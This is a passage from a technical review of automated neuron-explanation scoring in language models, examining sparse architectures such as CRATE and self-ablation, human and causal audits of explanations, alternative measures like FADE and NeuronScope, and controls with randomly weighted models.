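*Sparse Transformer* attributes the gain to sparsity because the dense model of the same width scores only 0.667. I think that's right, but sparsity could raise the score in two ways. The neurons might have specialised during training, or the gate might remove the hardest examples from the test. A dense ReLU neuron counts as active whenever its summed input is above zero, so some of its active examples are too weak to be covered by a description based on the strongest activations. In the sparse model, an activation counts only if it is among the top 8 of 8,192. Favouring strong activations when picking examples reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

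One could separate the two by applying the same top-8 gate to the wide dense model only during scoring. If its score rose to about 0.87, specialisation during training would have contributed little. When Paulo and colleagues used a similar gate to compare neurons with SAE features, the neurons still scored much worse, so I expect some of the gap to remain. Even if the gate accounted for the whole gap, the sparse model would still have a real advantage, because the activations its gate removes have no effect on its output, whereas a dense model may depend on its weak activations.

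*Sparse Transformer* also describes a second experiment, on compressing specialised neurons. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's layers of 8,192, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. They then measured how strongly each dense neuron responded, on average, when each sparse neuron was active. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total. The four most influential sparse neurons for one dense neuron relate to body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The two layers compute nearly the same function, so scoring both would be an unusually clean test of whether explanation scores detect polysemanticity.

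### Sparse coding inside each layer

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, changed much more than the activation function. Their architecture, CRATE (Coding RAte TransformEr), comes from a mathematical objective that favours compact and sparse representations. Its attention layers use one matrix where GPT-2 uses three, and a sparse coding step replaces the MLP layer.

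Sparse coding tries to rebuild the residual stream z as a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary D is a matrix with one column per neuron, and the neurons' activations are the weights. CRATE finds them in two rounds:

a₁ = ReLU(η Dᵀz − ηλ)

a₂ = ReLU(a₁ + η Dᵀ(z − D a₁) − ηλ)

The step size η and the sparsity parameter λ are both 0.1. In the first round, a neuron is active only if its column's match with z exceeds a threshold. In the second, D a₁ is the active neurons' reconstruction of z so far, and each neuron adjusts according to how well its column matches the part of z that D a₁ leaves out. Neurons with similar columns therefore compete. The layer outputs D a₂.

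Although CRATE is designed to produce sparsity, Bai and Ma found that its activations were denser than those in GPT-2's MLP layers. They attribute this to how the layers update the residual stream. GPT-2's layers add the neurons' output to the stream, whereas CRATE replaces the stream with D a₂, so its neurons have to carry everything in it.

They trained CRATE and GPT-2 models on the same text with the same depth and the same number of neurons per layer. Mistral-7B-instruct was the explainer and Llama-2-7B the simulator, both small models. They used top-and-random scoring, random-only scoring with five excerpts, and an imitation of Anthropic's method with excerpts of at most eight tokens. These are the average scores, as correlations multiplied by 100:

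| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic-style: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 in every comparison with two or more layers, but lower in all three comparisons with one layer. If sparse coding made neurons easier to explain in general, it should help in a one-layer model too. GPT-2's scores are also erratic. Its random-only score drops from 8.9 to 1.95 when one layer is added, a change about as large as the biggest gap between the two architectures.

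Bai and Ma report that CRATE improves on GPT-2 by up to 103%. That figure comes from the random-only scores of the six-layer models, 6.36 for CRATE and 3.14 for GPT-2. Their appendix labels these scores as percentages, so the correlations are 0.064 and 0.031, and the gain is 0.032. The relative gains in random-only scoring are larger with two layers (256%) and three layers (515%) because GPT-2's scores there are close to zero. At 12 layers, CRATE's lead in top-and-random scoring is less than 0.005.

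Individual neurons can score much higher. One in the three-layer CRATE model scored 0.44 with an explanation about mRNA expression, carbohydrate metabolism and cancer cells. The two top excerpts shown for it contain "overexpressed" and "overexpression", so a better explainer might have given a much simpler explanation.

The choice of simulator also affects how the models compare. Bai and Ma repeated the top-and-random scoring of some models with Llama-2-70B, a simulator ten times larger than the original, keeping GPT-3.5 as the explainer. With the smaller simulator, the two-layer CRATE model averaged 7.75 and the two-layer GPT-2 model 4.35. With the larger one, they averaged 7.25 and 7.1. CRATE's lead in the three-layer models fell from 4.6 to 1.6, while GPT-2's lead in the one-layer models grew from 5.1 to 7.0. Only the six-layer result stayed roughly the same. The researchers conclude that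 the simulator doesn't affect the essential conclusions, but CRATE's lead in the two-layer models nearly disappears with the larger simulator.

The choice of layers also affects the comparison. The six-layer averages leave out the last layer because earlier work found that CRATE's last layer was biased towards its training task. Including it would reduce CRATE's lead on the top-and-random score from 2.6 to 1.9. GPT-2 also scores higher than CRATE in the first layer of these models, 13.7 to 10.5.

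CRATE's lead is largest in random-only scoring, which Bai and Ma interpret as evidence that its neurons avoid firing on irrelevant text. Density suggests almost the opposite explanation, because random-only scoring favours neurons that are active often, and CRATE's neurons are the denser ones. Some neurons in the 12-layer GPT-2 had no activation in the random excerpts, so Bai and Ma left them out of their score plots.

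CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. Its loss is 4.06 with one layer, 3.55 with two and 3.46 with three, compared with 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11 for GPT-2. Even the three-layer CRATE model predicts worse than the two-layer GPT-2. Bai and Ma considered whether poor prediction might itself raise the scores. They found that a CRATE model scored lower halfway through training than at the end, and that the two-layer CRATE model has lower loss and higher scores than the one-layer model. Both findings are evidence against that explanation, but among the GPT-2 models, the one-layer model has the highest loss and the highest scores.

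CRATE also has fewer parameters than GPT-2 because it reuses its matrices: 81.2 million compared with 123.6 million at 12 layers. The 12-layer CRATE still scores higher on all three tests than the six-layer GPT-2, which has almost the same number of parameters. Parameter count is therefore unlikely to explain CRATE's higher scores, though these two models differ in depth.

Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders on both architectures. For CRATE, this lowered the top-and-random score by 10.2 and raised the Anthropic-style score by 34.8. These are total changes over the six layers of the one-, two- and three-layer models, which average −1.7 and +5.8 per layer. For GPT-2, the changes were +6.5 and +38.1. Because the autoencoder helped CRATE less on both tests, they conclude that CRATE's neurons were already closer to optimal.

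The same autoencoder features score worse than the model's neurons on one test and much better on the other. Bai and Ma say that the activations of GPT-2's autoencoder are nearly 99% sparse and that this hurts its scores on long excerpts. A feature that fires on a single token is active on 1.6% of a 64-token excerpt and 12.5% of an eight-token one, so excerpt length alone could make a large difference. I wouldn't use either test's result to decide which architecture has the better neurons.

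### Gating neurons only during training

The neurons of a gated model might score well only because the gate hides their weak activations. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a gate during training and removing it afterwards. The finished model is a standard transformer, and its neurons can still be weakly active.

During training, the model processes each text in two parallel versions, one ordinary and one with all but k units switched off in each MLP and attention layer. Extra gating weights determine which units stay on. The training loss is the sum of the two versions' losses. Selecting exactly the top k units gives no useful gradient for the gating weights, so the researchers update them using the gradient of a softmax, a smooth substitute. The softmax's temperature is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest values.

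The researchers trained eight variants of a 3-million-parameter model on TinyStories, with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The "local" variants select active units separately in each layer, while the "global" variants select them for all layers after a first pass through the whole network. Because of the cost, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to compute explanation scores for only one variant, global with k = 2. The average score across all its neurons was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the baseline.

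Every variant predicted text worse than the baseline. The baseline's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 5.73, the scored variant's was 6.66, and the others ranged from 6.47 to 6.97. The baseline and the scored variant differ by 0.15 in loss, about 15 times the typical difference between SoLU and its own baseline. A model with a higher loss may have learned fewer of the subtle patterns that are hard to put into words, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary model with the scored variant's perplexity to rule this out.

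Other measurements also favour the variant that Ferrao and colleagues scored. They used a search procedure to find the connections a model needs to work out who receives something in a sentence, and it found 79 in the baseline and 30 in the variant. A sparse autoencoder trained on one of the variant's layers used an average of 4.57 features per token, compared with 7.22 for the baseline, and preserved slightly more of the model's performance. Neuron to Graph, the program that turns a neuron's triggers into token patterns, also produced sparser patterns for the variant in every layer.

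It isn't clear how far this extends to the other seven variants. The variant with explanation scores ties for the fewest connections, and the number of connections doesn't change consistently with k. The local variants needed 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections for k = 8, 4, 2 and 1. All eight variants needed fewer than 79, which suggests the method has a real effect, but the differences between them look like noise.

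Ferrao and colleagues describe their result as more interpretability with less sparsity. They infer the drop in sparsity from a normalised sum of the model's weights, which rose from 0.44 to 0.73. But the size of the weights doesn't determine how often neurons are active. This model's neurons could be active more often than the baseline's, less often, or equally often, and each case would affect the explanation score differently.

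### Loss, density, random seeds and untrained models

These experiments control for different things. OpenAI's is missing from the table because its announcement has too little detail.

| Experiment | Loss compared with the baseline | Neuron density | Models trained per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Mostly within 0.01 | Not matched | One at each size |
| Sparse Transformer | Equal to one of the baselines | Much lower than in the dense models | One at each width and K |
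| CRATE | 0.23 to 0.35 higher with one to three layers | Higher than in GPT-2 | One at each depth |
| Self-ablation | 0.15 higher | Not reported | One for each of eight variants |

The first two experiments show that a modified model can match the loss of a standard one, but the two can still differ in other ways. To match the loss, the SoLU model needed a LayerNorm that lets through features SoLU would otherwise suppress, and the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons.

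None of the experiments matched density, which can raise or lower a score even when a neuron is equally easy to describe. The researchers have released all 35 models from *Sparse Transformer*, so matching density would be fairly easy with those. A layer with M = 1 and K = 8 has 8 of its 256 neurons active, and a layer with M = 8 and K = 64 has 64 of 2,048. Both have an average density of 3.1%, despite the eightfold difference in width. If such pairs scored about equally while scores varied a lot across densities, density would be the more likely cause of the differences. Individual neurons would still differ in how often they fire, so matching them one by one would be better.

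The experiments also don't repeat training with different random seeds. A model's seed sets its initial weights and often the order of its training text, so two models with the same design can end up with different neurons. All 35 models in *Sparse Transformer* share one seed, which makes the comparison tidier but doesn't show how much a score would change with another seed. The intervals in its table can't include that variation, and neither can the variances that Bai and Ma report, which describe differences between the layers of one model.

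Variation between seeds may not matter much for the largest gaps. A new seed would be unlikely to move a model from 0.67 to 0.87, and SoLU's advantage appeared at four model sizes. It matters more for self-ablation, where the gap is 0.05. If model-level scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.042, so a gap of 0.05 would be unremarkable even if the two designs were equally interpretable. Scoring more neurons wouldn't help, because Ferrao and colleagues already scored all of them.

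None of the four experiments reports scores for an untrained model, either. The closest is Bai and Ma's half-trained version of CRATE, which had already been trained on 79 billion tokens. An untrained control is especially useful when the architecture changes, because a top-8 gate makes neurons sparse even if their weights are random. If the sparse design scored higher than the dense one before training, part of the final gap would come from the gate rather than from training.

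## Checks against human judgement, new inputs and causal tests

A higher average score is useful only if explanations with higher scores are more often true. An explanation is true of a neuron if the neuron fires on the text the explanation describes and on little else. Simulating the neuron on ten excerpts is not enough to confirm this. Researchers have compared scores with people's preferences, neurons' behaviour on newly written sentences, and the effects of altering a neuron while the model runs.

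### OpenAI's own checks

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, so the two could share associations that mean nothing to a person. An odd phrase might then predict a neuron's activations well without helping a person understand the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry steganography, and report that OpenAI tested for it by checking which explanations people preferred. People preferred the ones that scored well.

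This makes it unlikely that high scores come mainly from a private code. But people preferring one explanation of a neuron over another doesn't show that scores are comparable between neurons, let alone between models. People's judgements can also be unreliable. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes crowd workers' ratings as often noisy and expensive.

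Human ratings also depend on which inputs the raters see. Suppose a neuron in an image model fires only on pets. Raters who see only the images that activate it most will accept "animals" as readily as "pets", because both fit every image. To notice the difference, they would have to see that the neuron doesn't respond to a bear or a flamingo. Oikarinen and colleagues, who use this example, show that rating only the top inputs amounts to measuring recall, which can't reveal that an explanation is too broad.

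OpenAI's other check was ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones in the running model and measures how far the output moves:

A = 1 − E[D(mₛ, m)] / E[D(m_μ, m)]

Here m is the model's normal output, a probability for every possible next token. mₛ is the output with simulated activations, and m_μ is the output with the neuron fixed at its average activation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens in a text, and E is the average over texts. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.010 and simulated activations shift it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the simulation does no better than the average activation, and a negative score means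 it does worse.

OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score. Rough agreement is expected because, for small changes, D grows with the square of the error in the activation. If an error of a given size mattered equally at every token, the ablation score would roughly equal R², so with well-scaled predictions a correlation of 0.8 would correspond to an ablation score of about 0.64. This relationship may not hold if the simulator gets the sizes of the activations wrong, or if the neuron affects the output much more on some tokens than on others.

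But this agreement can't reveal an error that affects both scores. Both use the same explanation, simulator and texts, so if an explanation wrongly covers a word that never appears in those texts, neither score will fall.

### An audit with new sentences

Jing Huang, Chris Potts and colleagues tested explanations on new text in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations score at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the explanation and on no others.

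They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To catch explanations that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. To catch explanations that left something out, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted. They checked the results by hand, found that over 95% of the sentences were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is poor at spelling because it doesn't see individual letters, so they used a program instead for explanations about spelling.

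On average, the neurons fired on about 64% of the strings that their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered about 50% of the strings that made the neurons fire (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real explanations do contain information. Within the sample, however, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original explanation score, so a neuron that scored 0.95 was no more likely to have an accurate explanation than one that scored 0.80.

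The explanation for one neuron was "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron was said to respond to small or minor changes, but it responded about as strongly to big or major ones. Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations that had missed something and found at least six such confusions with opposites. Most of the missed text was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

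The high original scores are not a contradiction. Recall the neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a share q of texts contain "2001", the chance of finding it in at least one of five random excerpts is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, and it would take nearly 700 to have an even chance. The audit would use "2001" in about half of its sentences for this explanation, and so find a precision of 0.5. Texts that mention 2000 often mention 2001 as well, so the five top excerpts might expose the mistake in this example, but they wouldn't for words that rarely appear together.

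A missed meaning can be equally hard to detect. Zhang and Wang point out that for the feature that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, an explanation mentioning only Socrates can get a perfect yes-or-no score on random text, because the judge can answer "no" every time.

### Swapping activations

A neuron can respond to a concept even if the model doesn't use that neuron when handling the concept. Huang and colleagues tested for this by running GPT-2 XL on one sentence, recording some neurons' activations, and inserting them while the model processed another sentence. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If it relies on the chosen neurons for the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

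They grouped neurons whose explanations referred to the same concept. The six concepts covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total, and each had two tasks:

| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting units; comparing numbers |
| Verbs | 9% | Choosing a tense; telling whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
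| Names of people | 1% | Choosing a matching pronoun; recalling a person's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a tense; naming the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Matching verb to subject; matching pronoun to noun |

For each task, they filled a sentence template with at least 30 strings and checked that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. They then made 256 pairs of sentences and counted how often a swap produced the expected answer. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons, choosing them at random, by their GPT-4 explanation scores for the concept, or by their actual activations. The last method favours neurons that are active on the concept's tokens and inactive on the other tokens in the test sentences.

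On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation score did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched a concept by activation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping them all. Further into the network, the researchers had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers at once to see an effect. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. They conclude that using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as choosing at random.

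### How far the criticism reaches

The correlation of −0.1 comes from neurons that all scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. If the correlation between score and F1 were ρ across all neurons, and the sample's scores had only a fraction u of the full spread, then with a straight-line relationship the sample's correlation would be about

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across all neurons but only 0.05 in the sample. A correlation of 0.6 across all neurons would then shrink to 0.18 in the sample. With 300 neurons, the standard error is about 0.06, so a correlation of −0.1 is still well below 0.18. The cut-off therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all. The relationship may also be nonlinear, since the score might separate useless explanations from decent ones but not decent from excellent. The audit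 has no data below 0.8, and most model averages lie far below that.

Counting every activation above zero makes high recall hard to achieve, because the explanation has to cover even text that barely activates the neuron. OpenAI had claimed only that its best explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The same rule makes high precision easier, because a faint activation on a described word counts as a success. A higher threshold would probably raise recall and lower precision.

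The threshold doesn't seem to be the main problem. In the audit, Huang and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that can place the threshold wherever it works best, and this raised the average F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. Using 16 neurons with similar explanations raised it to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so a probe can extract a lot of information about a concept from neurons whose explanations are unrelated to it.

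Part of the disagreement may also come from vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, leaves unclear whether pasta counts, so GPT-3.5 and the simulator could treat it differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations. That would remove the ambiguity, but people would need training to read the explanations.

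The activation swaps also test more than the explanations claim. A neuron that responds equally to every year has the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so swapping its activations changes nothing, even though "years" describes it perfectly. A single neuron may also matter little because thousands of others carry the same information. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that a neuron's explanation is wrong. But these two problems don't explain why whole groups chosen by explanation score did so badly, since groups chosen by actual activation did much better on the same tasks. The activation method had the advantage, though, of using the test sentences themselves.

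These findings do not show that scores rank models wrongly, since the audit covered only GPT-2 XL. If explanations of two models contained the same kinds of errors to the same degree, the better model could still score higher. The ranking could be wrong if one model's explanations have more of the errors that the score misses. This could easily happen with a sparser model, because overly broad explanations of rare neurons are especially hard to catch. Auditing a random sample of neurons from both models, including low-scoring ones, would show whether this affects a particular comparison.

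### Which measures detect a wrong explanation

The missing-label and extra-label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues imitate explanations that are too narrow and too broad. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, for real units as well as simulated ones. Only five of the 18 measures did. The table gives the results for real units:

| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
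|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
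| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. Cosine similarity is like correlation without subtracting the means. It passed, but Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of it because it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

The weakness of balanced accuracy also affects detection and fuzzing when they use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, because accuracy on such a test is balanced accuracy. The same weakness applies to the classification score of 0.866 in *Sparse Transformer*, although it doesn't by itself explain that model's large lead over the dense models.

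Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories, because random extra labels may not resemble a real mistake, such as describing a dog neuron as responding to animals. They got essentially identical results. They present passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a measure that passes could still fail in other ways.

An explanation can get the strength of the activation wrong. Zhang and Wang constructed 80 artificial features and compared each one's correct explanation with a version that swapped strong and middling activations. Both versions predicted activity on the same texts. A yes-or-no test in the style of detection or fuzzing scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 features, while predicting activations on a numerical scale, as OpenAI's simulator does, scored it higher for 67. Their own method, in which a language model uses the explanation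 to rank three texts with low, medium and high activations, scored it higher for all 80. Simulation is therefore worth the extra computation if strength matters, though the features were built to test exactly this.

### Four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, split the quality of a description into four measures, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To measure clarity, the judge writes text that fits the description. If P is the probability that this text activates the unit more than random natural text does, clarity is |2P − 1|, so a probability of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8. Responsiveness is calculated the same way, but compares natural texts that the judge rates as clearly expressing the concept with those it rates as not expressing it.

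Purity also uses those natural texts, but it is an average precision, so it falls when unrelated texts activate the unit strongly too. To test faithfulness, the researchers multiply the unit's activation by factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues a text, and measure how much more often the continuation expresses the concept.

They applied this to Transluce's descriptions of 1,000 random neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was worse. This suggests that choosing descriptions by simulation score does little to improve these other qualities. The comparison avoids the main statistical weakness of the GPT-2 XL audit because the whole sample includes neurons with low scores.

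Puri and colleagues also wrote new descriptions of the same neurons. These had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity, so better descriptions were available. Puri and colleagues attribute the difference to Transluce's explainer, which was trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. The difference may also arise because *FADE* selects texts by the absolute size of the activation, whereas Transluce describes positive and negative activations separately. A correct description of one direction could then score lower on purity because of texts that activate the neuron in the other direction.

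In a comparison of neurons and SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the winner depends on the measure:

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The neurons' higher clarity doesn't mean they are more specific. One feature responds to "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Newly written sentences about belts mostly don't activate it, so its clarity is low, although the description is nearly right. A neuron with two unrelated meanings can have high clarity even if its description mentions only one, because text written to fit that meaning will activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias towards overly narrow descriptions in methods that rely on generated inputs.

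The large gap in faithfulness between neurons and SAE features is partly due to the procedure. Puri and colleagues multiply a neuron's current activation by up to 50, but for an SAE feature they multiply the largest activation they observed. If a neuron's activation is near zero, even the largest factor barely changes it. The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept, and the researchers didn't check whether the altered model still produced coherent text. A faithfulness of 0.01 therefore doesn't show that a neuron's description is false or that the neuron does nothing.

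Descriptions based on a feature's effect on the output had the highest faithfulness (0.29, compared with 0.21 for the researchers' own activation-based descriptions) but lower clarity (0.38, compared with 0.57). A description can therefore capture how a feature affects the output without capturing when the feature activates.

### Neurons with several meanings

OpenAI's method also gives each neuron only one short explanation. Suppose a rarely active neuron is either on or off and has K unrelated meanings, all equally common. An explanation that describes one of them perfectly has a recall of 1/K and no false alarms, so it scores about 1/√K on a large random sample, or 0.45 for five meanings. With top-and-random scoring, the result depends on which meanings appear in the top excerpts. If those excerpts all show the meaning that the explanation describes, it could score close to 1.

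*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron a list of explanations. GPT-4o first writes several rough explanations from texts that activate the neuron strongly, then splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks one to represent each group. GPT-4o then revises each chosen condition for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

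They studied 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5. One Llama neuron responds to familiar words with altered spellings, irregular strings of letters with no recognisable base word, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. "Odd spellings" would loosely describe all three, but it would not give a simulator enough information to predict which odd spellings activate the neuron.

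However, the groups contain similar descriptions, which may not represent separate meanings. For a neuron that Transluce describes as responding to certain US cities, often ones with universities, *NeuronScope* lists the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The last description includes most of the others. The procedure can also lose meanings. One rough explanation of another neuron mentions words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of that neuron's six final explanations does.

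Revision raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The revised lists were compared with unrevised lists, so this shows that feedback from a simulator improves descriptions as measured by that simulator, but not that a list predicts a neuron's activations better than a single description. Liu and colleagues compare lists with single descriptions only through examples. They also intend each explanation to predict activations only on texts that fit its own meaning, which is easier than predicting all of the neuron's activations.

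A fairer test would join the list into one explanation, such as "altered spellings, or irregular strings of letters, or unusual runs of vowels", and score it on all of the neuron's text. *FADE* allows for this because it counts a description of a polysemantic neuron as good if it covers all the neuron's meanings. If the difference in the number of groups is real, limiting each neuron to one short explanation puts Llama at a disadvantage against Gemma, even if longer explanations would describe both models' neurons equally well.

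## Control tests with random models and rules that ignore the explanation

A control experiment removes what a score is supposed to measure and keeps everything else the same. If the score hardly falls, most of it must come from something else. An explanation score should depend on the explanation, so it should drop close to zero when the simulator gets an explanation of a different neuron. If a model-level score is evidence that training made neurons readable, it should be lower for a model with random weights.

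### Trained and random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored SAE features, not neurons, and trained separate SAEs on the residual stream of each version. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens have when they enter the residual stream:

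| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initial | From before training | From before training |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

Every version except the last, the noise control, gives a token such as "dog" the same input vector each time it appears. There, the vector changes each time, so the input doesn't identify the token.

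Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and then served as the scoring model in the fuzzing test. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the scoring model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For example, four randomly chosen features from layers 0 and 4 scored 0.96, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.84 in the trained version, and four from the same layers scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.46 and 0.57 in the noise control. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

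Scores also rose with model size in every version except the noise control. A large random model can therefore outscore a small random model, although neither has learned anything. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rose because larger models had larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

The features themselves did differ between the trained and random versions. To measure how far a feature depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated it most and worked out the share pᵥ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token v. The entropy of these shares is

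H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature is active on a single token, and grows as the activation spreads over more. In the trained model, entropy rose from early layers to late ones. In the random models, it was generally lower, and features didn't become more complex with depth.

Only the trained version had features with both high entropy and high scores, which the average score doesn't show. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to score worse. One feature in layer 12 of the initial version is active on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A feature in layer 20 of the re-randomised version is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". By contrast, a feature in layer 16 of the trained version, with an explanation about death, mourning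 and memorials, scored 0.87 even though its activation was spread over several tokens.

The explainer could miss even very simple rules. For example, it described the "Stark" feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

### What a random network leaves to explain

One reply to this result is that the scores are correct. The random network does contain a feature that is active on "trainers", and an explanation that names the word describes that feature accurately.

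The mathematics supports this. Suppose that each vector x entering a layer is a combination of a few active properties, such as which token is present. If z lists how strongly each property is present, D holds a direction for each property, and ε is a little noise, then

x = Dz + ε

Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same few properties are still active, but their directions are now those in WD. An SAE can be trained on Wx to find these directions, just as it could have been trained to find the old ones. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. SAEs could represent the outputs at least as sparsely as the inputs. Random networks might therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

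The noise control points the same way. Its weights are fully trained, yet its scores collapse once tokens no longer have consistent vectors.

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on their one-layer model in 2023 by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. The SAE still found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores separated the trained and random versions of that model, which fits the larger gap they found in small Pythia models.

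Under this reply, the individual scores remain valid, but one can infer less from their average. A high average means that the units are easy to describe, which can be true even if the model learned nothing worth describing.

Scoring an untrained copy of each architecture would show how much of its score is available without any learning, but subtracting that from the trained model's score isn't enough. In the largest Pythia model, the difference would be about zero, although training clearly changed what the features respond to. A comparison should also report how token-specific the units are, using this entropy or the lookup table of average activations per token that OpenAI used as a baseline.

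Results can also depend on how the weights are randomised. On several other SAE measures, the re-randomised versions were closer to the trained version than the initial one was. Heap and colleagues think this may be because re-randomising keeps the weights at their trained scale. Two architectures can start training with weights on very different scales, so it would be safer to test each with both initial and re-randomised weights.

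### Random feature directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained subject model but made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the direction each active feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third version, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest.

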